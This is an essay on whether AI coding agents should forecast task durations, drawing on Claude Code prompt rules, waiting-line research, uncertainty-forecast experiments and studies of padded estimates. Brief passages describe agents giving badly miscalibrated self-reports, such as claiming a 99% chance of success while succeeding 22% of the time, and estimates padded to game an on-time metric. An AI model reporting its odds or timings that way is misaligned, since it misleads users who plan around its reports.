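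By February 2026 the rule was broader. The page *Claude Code*, which covers version 2.1.50, instructs the agent never to predict how long a task will take, either for its own work or for users planning their projects. The phrases to avoid include "should be done in about 5 minutes" and "this is a quick fix". Another copy from early 2026, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has nearly the same rule but uses "avoid" instead of "never".

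Anthropic had probably dropped the rule by the summer. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, which a software company extracts from each release, shows nothing about time estimates among the instructions for doing tasks in version 2.1.186, from 22 June 2026. A month later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had cut over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It explains that the newer models can use judgement where older ones needed strict rules. The announcement doesn't mention time estimates, and the rule could still be in another part of the prompt, so it isn't certain that Anthropic removed it. If it did, the reason is unknown.

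Other companies give users some kind of forecast. When OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, it told users to expect a wait of 5 to 30 minutes. It is easier to give one range for a whole product when all its jobs are similar, but a coding agent may be asked for anything from a spelling correction to a rewrite. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, has shown a green, yellow or red confidence rating, which concerns success rather than time. Replit, which sells an agent for building apps, has let its agent include time estimates in its plans.

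### The case for silence

In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user reports that work the agent expects to take weeks always takes a few hours. Another user told the agent that it was an AI developer and asked for a better estimate. The agent replied that it had been estimating for a human developer, gave a new figure in minutes, and finished in half that time. The first user advised adding a standing instruction not to estimate, much as Anthropic had done.

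These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about an absurd estimate than a good one. Still, the anecdotes fit the measured tendency to overestimate. The overestimates that most discourage people from delegating are also the least likely to be corrected. If an agent predicts that a bug will take an hour and the developer delegates it anyway, she may find out 20 minutes later that the estimate was wrong. She won't learn this if the estimate leads her to fix the bug herself.

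An agent's own estimate could also discourage it. If it wrongly expects the next stage of a job to take two weeks, it may stop to ask whether it should continue, or settle for a smaller patch. Anthropic may have been trying to prevent this when it included "we can do this later" in its list of phrases to avoid, but banning the phrase wouldn't necessarily change the agent's judgement.

Silence also leaves the developer with no figure to mistake for a commitment, which can happen even when a forecast is accurate.

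None of this justifies a rule as broad as the one from February. "2-3 weeks" can be a sensible forecast for a team doing the work by hand, and a user may need that forecast to plan a project. Read literally, the rule would also stop the agent from reporting a time the harness had measured, such as the six minutes the login page's test suite takes.

### What users do when they don't know

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers. The interviewers asked each person to describe their two or three most recent waits. Participants found it very hard to predict how long a run would take. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the 12 used such tools several times a day, so inexperience doesn't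 explain the uncertainty.

Ten of the participants often watched the agent work, hoping to catch mistakes. Occasionally they did, as when one participant saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Mostly, they couldn't follow what the agent was doing and felt they were wasting time. One participant said they regularly missed the moment a run finished, even while watching for it.

Leaving the task during a wait wasn't much better. Eleven participants switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They often spent longer on the new activity than they had intended and lost track of the original task. An agent can also stall or need an answer from the user at any moment, so someone who leaves has to keep both tasks in mind.

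The participant's range of five seconds to an hour spans a factor of 720. If an agent's forecasts have no average bias and their errors have a spread of 1.25 on the log scale, about what AgentTime found, a forecast of 20 minutes has an 80% range of roughly 4 to 100 minutes, a factor of 25. That forecast is poor, but the user would still learn something from it. The participant was probably exaggerating, though, and the group used everything from chat assistants to video generators, so the range for any one tool would be narrower. A forecast may add very little for a user who sends an agent many similar tasks, because the agent may give nearly the same figure for all of them.

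The interviews also don't establish that a time estimate would have helped. Pu and colleagues later built Sidecar, a side chat where users can ask questions and develop ideas while the main agent works. In a test with 16 people, participants with Sidecar switched away less and felt less distracted, but reported a higher mental workload. The test compared Sidecar with ordinary waiting, and neither condition included a time estimate. A user who knows she has 12 minutes might plan them well, or might feel free to spend them on social media.

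### How a wait feels

Older research gives more direct reasons to tell people what to expect. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (1985), David Maister, who studied service businesses, proposed that uncertain waits feel longer than waits of a known length, and that unexplained waits feel longer than explained ones. Also in 1985, the computer scientist Brad Myers concluded from experiments and practical experience that percent-done progress indicators, the bars that fill up as a program works, make programs more attractive and more effective.

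Maister was writing about people who mostly had to stay in a queue or a waiting room. The developer can leave, so not knowing how long the task will take may be more of a problem for planning her time than for her comfort. An agent also usually can't count its remaining steps, whereas the programs that computer users waited for in the 1980s could count the files they had left to process.

People can also read meaning into a delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for writing tasks or for advice. Its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then appeared at the same speed for everyone. All the replies came from GPT-4o, but people who waited 2 seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 did. Many thought the delay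 meant the AI was deliberating, though the longer waits frustrated some people or made them doubt that the system was reliable.

The delay had no clear effect on how people used the chatbot, such as how often they sent a new prompt. Each participant had the same delay on every reply, so people could soon learn what to expect. This means the experiment can't separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of an uncertain one, and results from waits of a few seconds may not apply to waits of 20 minutes. It does suggest that satisfaction is a poor way to judge what to tell users about time. If people think better of the same answer because it came slowly, they might also approve of an inflated estimate that makes a job sound demanding.

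The same caution applies to explanations. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. These messages give users almost no information about what the system is doing or when it will finish.

### Saying something short of a time

An agent could list its steps instead of giving a time. The Claude Code prompts that banned estimates also included instructions to keep a to-do list and tick off each item as soon as it was done. For the login bug, the steps might be to reproduce the fault, find the cause, change the code and run the tests. The developer could then spot a wrong assumption without reading the agent's full reasoning, which the interview participants found hard to follow.

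A list is less reliable as a measure of progress. In an example from *Claude Code System Prompt*, the agent begins with two items, running a build and fixing any errors. The build turns up ten errors, and the agent adds an item for each. If those ten replace the second item, the agent goes from one of two items done to one of eleven, so a progress bar based on the list would fall from 50% to 9%. The bar would fall even though nothing has gone wrong and the list now describes the job in more detail. Items also differ in length, and the last one may take longer than all the others together.

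A rough order of magnitude, such as "minutes, not hours", requires a less accurate forecast than a number does. Suppose the agent forecasts 20 minutes for the login bug, again with no average bias and a spread of 1.25. The run will then take between one minute and one hour about 80% of the time. With the smaller spread of 0.8 from the worked example, this rises to about 91%. But if the agent has GPT-5.6 Sol's threefold bias, it will expect an hour and may choose the wrong category, so the forecast still needs correcting even for a rough estimate.

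Rough wording can also be too vague to act on. A run of two minutes and a run of 50 both take "minutes", but the developer would stay at her desk for the first and could go to lunch during the second. The waits that Pu and colleagues studied lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes. "A few minutes" would have been accurate for many of them, but it wouldn't have been enough for a user to decide whether to stay or leave. Rough wording is more useful for ruling out extremes, such as when someone expects an answer in seconds and the job may run all afternoon.

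A tool can notify the user when a task ends without predicting how long it will take. As Pu and colleagues point out, deep research tools already invite the user to leave and notify her when the report is ready. This works however badly the agent predicts its own speed, because the harness can detect when a run ends. The harness should also notify her when the agent needs an answer or a permission. Otherwise, a developer who goes to lunch for an hour could come back to find that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask which login page she meant. For someone about to leave her desk, how soon the agent may need her can matter more than when it will finish. The agent can reduce that uncertainty by asking its questions before it starts.

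Notifications do little to help with decisions she has to make before the run. She can't learn from them in advance whether the agent will take less than the 45 minutes she would need herself, or whether the fix is likely to be ready before a three o'clock call. If she asks for an estimate and the harness has a log of similar runs, withholding it leaves her guessing when a measured range is available. Without such a log, the agent could say it has no reliable basis for an estimate, list the steps and offer to notify her. That seems better than giving a precise-looking guess.

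## Do people decide better when a forecast states its uncertainty?

In experiments with frost forecasts and bus times, people made somewhat better decisions when they saw how uncertain the forecast was. But they were given correct probabilities and had dozens of chances to practise, and people using an AI agent usually have neither.

### Salting the roads

Much of the evidence comes from two University of Washington psychologists, Joslyn and LeClerc, who published *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail. Joslyn and LeClerc adapted a task from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), which found that people decided better when they knew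 the chance of frost.

Each participant ran a simulated company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, while leaving the roads unsalted brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Participants saw the actual temperature after each decision, and at the end they received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is higher than 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

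In the first experiment, 304 students saw one of four kinds of forecast. One gave only the expected temperature. The others added either the chance of frost as a percentage, the chance as a frequency (such as "20 out of 100 days like this"), or a computer system's advice, which was to salt whenever the chance was 17% or more. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half the nights and 6.5°F for the other half. The table covers the 150 or so students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is how much more a student's choices would cost on average than the best possible choices, which removes the effect of luck.

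| Forecast | Extra cost per night, accurate forecasts | Extra cost per night, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Both groups that saw a probability decided better than the group that saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. But the saving was modest. With accurate forecasts, adding a percentage cut the average cost from $1,064 a night to $1,015, or about 5%. The best possible choices would have cost $924, and a student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have paid $1,000. With the inaccurate forecasts, the chance of frost was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night, but no group came close to doing so.

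The students took too many risks, even when they knew the odds. Those who saw percentages and reported a cut-off said they salted at about 31% on average, far above the 17% at which salting became worthwhile. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, the percentage group failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group. They made up for this by salting needlessly less often when the chance was 10% to 16%, doing so 10% of the time, compared with 30%. Of the 155 students who saw a probability, only two described comparing it with the ratio of the cost to the penalty. A user who hears that a run has a 20% chance of being late may likewise ignore the risk, even when being late would be expensive.

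### Advice, and what happens after errors

Following the computer's advice every night would have given the best possible result, but students with advice did not do significantly better than those with only a temperature. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained to some how the system calculated its advice and to others why following it would pay off over many nights. Neither explanation lowered average costs or increased trust. Advice did reduce wrong choices on nights near the 17% threshold, from 41% to about 35%.

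A third experiment combined advice with a probability. The average cost was $1,034 a night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination produced the best decisions, but no group in this experiment saw a probability without advice, so the conclusion relies on comparing different experiments. An earlier conference summary by LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that adding advice brought no improvement over the probability alone. Most of the benefit likely comes from the probability.

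A probability was especially useful when the forecasts became less accurate. If forecasts often miss by several degrees, frost is more likely after a forecast of 35°F, but the temperature alone doesn't show this. LeClerc compared nights when salting was the right choice under both the more accurate and the less accurate forecasts. With the less accurate forecasts, students who saw a probability salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), and the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

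Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more throughout, but errors reduced trust by about as much in every group. Students who started with the inaccurate forecasts rated their trust in the later, accurate ones at 2.4, compared with 2.9 for students who saw the accurate ones first. Among those who started with the inaccurate forecasts, adding a probability no longer led to significantly better decisions. Tiredness could explain part of this, since the accurate forecasts came late in a long task. But it suggests that an agent whose first few estimates are badly wrong may struggle to regain the user's trust with better ones.

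### Catching the bus

A bus forecast is more like an agent's forecast, because it predicts a time. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts when buses will arrive. They most often wanted to know when to leave and how long they would wait. The app gave them a single time, and they also wanted to know how likely that time was to be right or to change unexpectedly. One user stayed home because the app showed a delay, then missed the bus when it came on time.

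To show the uncertainty on a phone screen, Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot. It divides all the possible arrival times into equally likely slices and draws one dot for each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so the user can estimate a probability by counting. For the developer's login bug, with a median run time of 20 minutes and a spread of 0.8, the first dot falls at 4 minutes and the last at 96. Turned on its side and grouped into columns of ten minutes, the plot looks like this:

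| Run time (minutes) | Dots |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | ●●●● |
| 10–20 | ●●●●●● |
| 20–30 | ●●●● |
| 30–40 | ●● |
| 40–50 | ● |
| 50–60 | ● |
| Over 60 | ●● |

If she has a call in 40 minutes, she can count four dots after that time and see that there is about a 20% chance the run will still be going. The dots show when the run might end, but not whether the fix will work.

Kay and colleagues then asked 541 people, most of them OneBusAway users, to read probabilities from several displays. When the true chance was 50%, people's answers had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with a 20-dot plot and 13 with a smooth probability curve. A 100-dot plot was no better than the curve, probably because people stopped counting. But people rated the 20-dot plot's appearance only 43 out of 100, against 66 for the curve.

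In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested whether such displays lead to better decisions. They recruited 408 people online and gave each person one of ten displays. Each person decided 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop, and learned after each decision whether they had caught the bus. In one scenario, they were at home watching television before meeting friends for brunch. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. The coins became a cash bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40.

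By the last decision, people who saw a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a time. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than that of the time-only group. People who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each possible arrival time did nearly as well.

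The results for text matter more for agents, which mostly answer in sentences. Three of the displays gave the most likely arrival time and a second time, with the chance that the bus would come at the second time or later. When that chance was 60% or 99%, people did almost as well as with 20 dots. When it was 85%, they did little better than when shown no uncertainty, and hardly improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have read 85% as almost certain. They also note that one probability can't suit every decision, since someone going to an important meeting should accept less risk than someone going to a casual lunch. They don't expect 60% or 99% to work better everywhere. Only about 40 people used each display, so the poor result for 85% may be partly due to chance.

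Waiting for a bus also differs from waiting for an agent because a bus that comes early leaves without the passenger, whereas an agent's finished work is still there when the user returns. So the passenger needs to know the earliest time the bus is likely to arrive, while a developer with a call to make needs to know the latest time the agent is likely to finish.

### Misreadings and reluctant users

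Some people mistake a range that expresses uncertainty for two definite predictions. Fernandes and colleagues describe this error, which Savelli and Joslyn identified in weather forecasts and called a deterministic construal error. When a forecast gives a range for the day's highest temperature, some readers take the bottom of the range as the night's lowest temperature. A user could similarly read "7 to 56 minutes" as a first draft after 7 minutes and a finished fix after 56. Fernandes and colleagues think text may be less prone to this error than pictures. An agent can reduce the risk by stating what the range describes, as in "the whole job will probably take between 7 and 56 minutes."

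Other people understand the uncertainty but don't want to see it. In the study by Kay and colleagues, most participants liked the idea of seeing it, but some thought a single time was enough, and a few objected. Five worried that they would become responsible for a wrong decision, whereas someone who misses a bus now "can just blame the app". Many of those who commented also doubted that they could use the displays while walking to a stop.

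The finding that people generally decide better when a forecast states its uncertainty is well supported. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), a systematic review, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities when forecasters present them suitably, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. *Decisions With Uncertainty* (2013), a review by Joslyn and LeClerc, adds that the advantage depends critically on how the forecast expresses the uncertainty. The evidence for particular formats is weaker. The dotplot results come from two studies by overlapping teams, and the case for adding advice rests on an experiment that lacked the necessary comparison group.

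### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A company might leave out the uncertainty because it fears that users will trust its agent less. Two sets of large experiments suggest that a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, and that a vague statement of uncertainty reduces it more.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people short texts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some texts gave only a single number, while others added a range or a vague statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveying 10,519 people in 12 countries and another 2,309 in the United Kingdom. The table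 shows the change in trust compared with a single number, in standard deviations.

| | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague statement | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | No clear change | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | No clear change | −0.09 |
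| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom | No clear change | −0.25 | No clear change | No clear change |

Most of these texts described the present or the past, and people might react differently to an uncertain forecast. The British study tested this by having half the participants read a prediction of daily deaths in the coming week, which for some included a range of 371 to 1,081. They trusted the predictions about as much as other participants trusted figures for the past week, and adding the range had no clear effect on trust. Other studies are less consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite one, also about COVID-19, in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

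One reason ranges reduce trust only slightly may be that readers give them little attention. In the British study, people who saw a range thought the number was no more uncertain than people who saw only the number did. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In two of their experiments, adding "estimated" or "around" before a number also had no noticeable effect. So an agent that answers "about 20 minutes" probably hasn't told the user that the run could take an hour. Adding "but it could be longer" might make her more cautious, but it wouldn't help her plan and could reduce her trust more than a range would.

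None of these experiments found that stating uncertainty increased trust, although it did in the road-salting task. This may be because the road managers saw what happened each night. A temperature forecast that misses by three degrees looks wrong, but a 20% chance of frost can be correct whether or not frost comes. People who read a single news item never see an outcome to check it against. An agent's user is more like the road managers, because she eventually learns how long the run took.

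Some loss of trust can also be reasonable. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who hadn't realised a number was uncertain should rely on it less after finding out. If an agent's time estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, users who trust them less will plan better.

### What an agent's user lacks

The stated probabilities in both the salting and the bus experiments were correct, because the researchers generated each night's temperature and each bus arrival from the same distribution they used for the forecast. Agents' probabilities can be far off, as when Gemini 3 Pro gave its work a 99% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. A user who acted on that figure would delegate nearly everything and be better off with no figure. The case for stating uncertainty therefore depends on the harness first correcting the agent's forecasts against past results.

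Participants also made their decisions in quick succession and saw each result at once. In the bus experiment, practice with the best displays improved decisions by about 5 percentage points, as much as those displays' final advantage over showing a time without its uncertainty. A developer might take weeks to see 40 forecasts, and she may learn only much later that a fix that looked finished had failed. By then, a new model or a faster server may have changed the forecasts' accuracy. She would be like a road manager whose forecasts change in quality without warning, except that the manager always found out the next morning.

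Participants in the experiments also knew exactly how much they would lose with each outcome, which users rarely know. Suppose the developer has promised to show a customer the repaired login page on a call in 50 minutes. She would lose the equivalent of 10 minutes' work by moving the call, and an hour's work by holding it without a fix. The ratio is the same as for salting, so she should move the call if the chance of having no fix by then is above 17%.

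The run has only a 13% chance of taking longer than 50 minutes, so a time forecast alone would lead her to keep the call as scheduled, however clearly it showed the uncertainty. But the fix also has a 30% chance of failing. If successful and failed runs take equally long, there is a 39% chance that she has no working login page when the call begins, and she should move it. Hardly any of the students in the salting experiment worked out a threshold, even when given the exact costs. If the agent knows when the call is, it can at least calculate the probability for her and tell her that she has a 61% chance of a working fix by then.

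## Should an agent pad its time estimates?

A padded estimate is set above the median completion time so that the work is late less often. Padding helps a user who loses more from a late result than from an early one, and the right amount depends on how much more. Studies of hospitals, shops and ride-hailing suggest that moderate padding pleases people who are committed to waiting but drives away people who have other options.

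### Choosing the amount from the costs

Suppose the developer will come back to the login bug at whatever time the agent announces. If the run is late, she sits and waits, and each late minute costs her L. If the run is early, the finished fix goes unused until she returns, and each early minute costs her E. Let F be the chance that the run ends by the announced time. Announcing one more minute saves her L if the run is late and costs her E if it isn't, so the extra minute is worth adding as long as

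L × (1 − F) > E × F

The best time to announce is the L / (L + E) quantile of the run time, where L is how bad each minute of lateness is for the user and E is how bad each minute of earliness is. If a late minute is three times as bad for the user as an early one, the best estimate is the 75% quantile, or about 34 minutes. If they are equally bad, it is the median, 20 minutes.

The same costs give a way to score the estimates afterwards. The pinball loss for a quantile q is

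q × (minutes late), or (1 − q) × (minutes early)

If an agent gives 34 minutes as its 75% quantile, the loss is 0.75 × 16 = 12 for a run that takes 50 minutes and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for a run that takes 26 minutes. This loss is a proper scoring rule for the 75% quantile, as the Brier score is for probabilities. The harness can also use the loss to choose an estimate from past runs. In the log of 19 bug fixes, the estimate with the lowest total loss at q = 0.75 is 35 minutes, the 15th shortest time.

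The right amount of padding depends on the user. Suppose a colleague delegates an identical bug, but his customers can't log in until he releases the fix. Each minute that a finished fix goes unused is three times as bad for him as a minute spent waiting at his desk, so his best estimate is the 25% quantile, about 12 minutes. The table gives each person's average loss, counting a minute of the less harmful kind as 1.

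| Announced time (minutes) | Developer (late minutes cost 3) | Colleague (early minutes cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 52 | 20 |
| 20 | 39 | 24 |
| 34 | 33 | 47 |
| 56 | 41 | 97 |

The estimate that suits the developer more than doubles her colleague's loss. Too much padding also hurts the developer, since an estimate of 56 minutes is slightly worse for her than the unpadded 20. An agent that multiplies every forecast by the same safety factor will therefore serve some users badly, however accurate its forecasts are.

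The rule assumes that every late minute does the same harm. That isn't true when the developer has a customer call at a fixed time, because she then needs to know how likely it is that a working fix will be ready before the call starts. A notification when the run ends reduces the harm from estimates that are too long or too short, so the choice of estimate matters less.

### People who are committed to waiting

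In the most direct test of padding, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to predict each patient's wait at a city hospital, then announced the median, the 70% quantile or the 90% quantile (*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*). Announcing the median had no effect on satisfaction. Both padded figures raised it, and the 70% quantile raised it most. Averaged over all the announcements, satisfaction was 21% higher than with no announcement, according to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*.

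Ansari and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Patients compare their wait with the announced one and dislike a late minute more than they enjoy an early one, which favours padding. But a longer announcement is more disappointing to hear, and at the 90% quantile this cancels part of the benefit. If satisfaction followed the cost rule, a best quantile of 70% would mean that late minutes weigh about 2.3 times as much as early ones. However, the researchers tested only three announcements, so the best quantile could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, and the ratio anywhere from 1 to 9.

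The comparison may not isolate the effect of padding. Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022) describes four one-week trials in which patients were told nothing, the predicted wait, 20% more than predicted, or 40% more. If each policy had its own week, a quiet week could have raised satisfaction regardless of padding. DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients’ Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021) reports that patients who waited longer than announced were less satisfied than patients who waited just as long after an overestimate, a difference that is harder to attribute to a quiet week.

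Telephone callers react to lateness in a similar way. *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time* (Webb, Yu and Bretthauer, 2020) found that each minute past the announced wait raised callers' hang-up rate by up to 52%, while each minute still left before the announced time lowered it by much less. Callers who stayed on the line took up to 21 seconds longer to serve for each late minute. *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, a study of two call centres at an Israeli bank, found that callers who waited 90 seconds or more were averse to lateness even when the bank didn't announce a wait time, presumably because they had formed their own expectations.

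A user can also give up too soon. If the developer is told "20 minutes" and cancels the run at 25, she may lose a fix that would have been ready at 26. A padded estimate makes that less likely, although telling her clearly that half of such runs take longer than 20 minutes might work as well.

### People with other options

A longer estimate can also make people leave before they start waiting. *Call Centers with Delay Information* (2011) models callers who hang up on hearing a long wait announced and callers who hang up when the wait exceeds the announcement. With a padded estimate, more callers leave at the announcement and fewer leave later because the wait ran over.

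*Delay Information in Virtual Queues* reports a randomized experiment in which a ride-hailing company tested shorter and longer wait estimates across 1,425,745 rides. A third of the rides got the neutral estimate, a third a shorter one and a third a longer one, while the actual waits were the same.

| Neutral estimate | Padded estimate | Increase in likelihood of abandoning the ride |
|---|---|---|
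| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.2% |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 14.1% |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 19.6% |

Georgia Tech reports that adding one minute to the estimate reduced the share of riders who waited longer than their first estimate by 80%, while the overall abandonment rate stayed the same. The longer estimate put riders off, but it also counted down more often during the same wait, which encouraged them to stay. A little padding may therefore make overruns less common with almost no effect on how many users leave.

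Underestimates can lose riders too. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Wait Time Perception and Discrepancy*, Wang, Singh and Zhang (2025) interviewed 52 passengers and 50 drivers who used DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing service. They found that inaccurate wait estimates upset passengers, disrupted their plans and could send them to a competitor.

*Sooner or Later?* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when Collage.com, an online shop that prints customers' photos on products such as mugs, changed its delivery promises without changing its deliveries. The company had promised the same speed everywhere, but halfway through a six-month period in 2016 and 2017, it began to account for the distance to the supplier. The promise became faster in 13.5% of cities and slower in 58.5%, according to Emory Business' *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020). Cui and colleagues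 compared the changes in those cities with the rest, using 212,340 transactions. Promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73%, profits by 2.0% and the value of each order by 3.5%. Promising it one day later had similar effects in the other direction. But faster promises also led to more product returns and fewer repeat customers.

These results come from a company that was already very cautious. Cui, Lu and colleagues report in the appendix to *Promising Delivery Speed in Online Retail* that only 1.8% of its orders arrived late. By the cost rule, a rate that low makes sense only if a late day costs about 55 times as much as an early one. Promising delivery three days sooner would have made 13.7% of orders late. Cui and colleagues calculated that the best promise depended on the value of a customer's future orders. When that value was low, the best promise was at least a day faster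 than the existing one, but above a certain value the existing promise was already best.

Evidence from a food delivery platform is more favourable to padding. *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* found that customers were less likely to order again after a late delivery and more likely to after an early one. It concluded from the platform's records and an online experiment that cautious estimates lose some current orders but gain a larger number of future ones.

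The developer has more options before she delegates than once the agent is working. At the start, she compares the agent's estimate with the 45 minutes she would need herself. If the agent gives its 90% quantile, 56 minutes, she may well do the work herself, even though the run has an 84% chance of ending in less time than she would take. The run may also fail, which is a separate reason to hesitate. If the agent estimates 34 minutes, she would still delegate. The estimate that would make the wait most pleasant can therefore lead her to the wrong decision about delegating.

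### Does finishing early earn any credit?

One argument for padding is that users will be pleased when the work finishes early. That may depend on whether they took the estimate as a forecast or a promise. *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (Gneezy and Epley, 2014) found that people disliked broken promises but gave hardly any extra credit for exceeded ones.

Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress* describes an experiment in which 60 students earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40. Each student had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had some partners solve five, some ten and some 15. Students were less happy when the partner broke the promise, but no happier with 15 puzzles than with ten, even though the extra puzzles earned them money. They also didn't think a partner who solved 15 had worked harder than one who solved ten.

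Gneezy got the idea from Amazon parcels, which always arrived earlier than promised without making her feel grateful, according to PsyPost. But she distinguishes promises from expectations. In another of her experiments, reported by Time, people were happier when a result exceeded their expectations than when it met them. So a user who gets the fix after 20 minutes might be pleased if they took "34 minutes" as a forecast, but might only think the agent kept its word if they took it as a commitment. The puzzle experiment varied how much work the partner did, not how soon it was ready, so its result may not apply to waiting times. Still, it supports padding estimates to avoid being late much better than padding them to impress people.

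### What happened to airline schedules

Airlines have padded their schedules for decades, and their punctuality is measured against times they set themselves. *Where did the time go?* (Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem, 2018) derives the best posted flight time from a version of the cost rule. Each posted minute costs the airline c, through crew pay and passengers who prefer shorter flights, and each late minute costs it ℓ. Posting another minute always costs c but saves ℓ only if the flight is late, so the best chance of arriving on time is (ℓ − c)/ℓ. This is the same quantile as before, with E = c and L = ℓ − c. If a late minute costs four times as much as a posted one, the airline should aim to be on time for 75% of flights.

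Zhang and colleagues applied the model to 43 million US flights, on routes that the same airlines served every year from 1997 to 2017. Posted times rose by 8.1%, about twice as much as actual times. Delta's flight from Albuquerque to Atlanta took four minutes longer in 2017 than in 1997, but its posted time was 16 minutes longer. Before 2000, most posted times included no padding above the average of past flights, but by 2017, 88% were padded. More than 45% of the increase came from airlines aiming for a higher on-time rate, not from slower or less predictable flights. The model explains over 99% of the variation in posted times, but route length alone would explain most of that, so the fit is weak evidence that airlines weigh the costs this way.

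*Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Yuan and Lederman, 2018) found that scheduled flight times were about eight minutes longer in 2016 than in 1990 for the same airline, route and month. Arrival delays fell even though flights took longer, because airlines had padded their schedules. *Harvard researcher unearths data airlines don't want you to notice* (Roytburg, 2025) reports an analysis by the economics student Maxwell Tabarrok, who estimates that the padding averages 20 minutes and costs passengers about $6 billion a year in lost time. His average looks high next to the other studies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, scheduled times exceeded actual times by about five minutes on average in 2017.

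Competition seems to limit padding. Airlines already flying a route tended to post shorter times when a competitor joined and longer times when one left. If competition caused these changes, padding could grow most where users have the fewest alternatives, such as at a company that has approved only one coding agent.

If an agent's estimates are judged only by the share of runs that finish within them, a provider could raise that share to nearly 100% by estimating two hours for every bug fix. The pinball loss would reveal this padding because it also penalizes every minute by which an estimate is too long.

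### Users who adjust and work that expands

Regular users may learn to discount a padded number. If a hospital department always adds 30 minutes, says Debo, one of the hospital researchers, its patients will eventually subtract 30 minutes from whatever they hear. Cui and colleagues include the same adjustment in their model, where shoppers expect a retailer that usually delivers early to do so again. Once users correct for the padding, the agent has to pad more to get the same effect, which further misleads new users who take the number literally.

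Other users may add their own margin. If the developer mistakes the agent's padded 34 minutes for a median and pads it by the same factor, she will plan for 59 minutes, which is about the 91% quantile. Padding also accumulates when an agent adds it to each part of a job. Three runs like this one, padded to 56 minutes each, total 167 minutes, although all three together have a 90% chance of finishing within about 140. The margin should therefore go on the total, and only after the harness has corrected the agent's usual bias. If an agent already overestimates threefold, padding to the 75% quantile would turn a 20-minute median into a 103-minute estimate.

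A longer estimate could also make the work take longer. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote that work expands to fill the time available for it. He meant it as satire, according to Time, but psychologists later tested it. In *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999), students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Those who learned before the third set that the fourth was cancelled spent longer on the third than students who still had another set to do. Two exact repetitions and a fourth study with a different design found the same effect.

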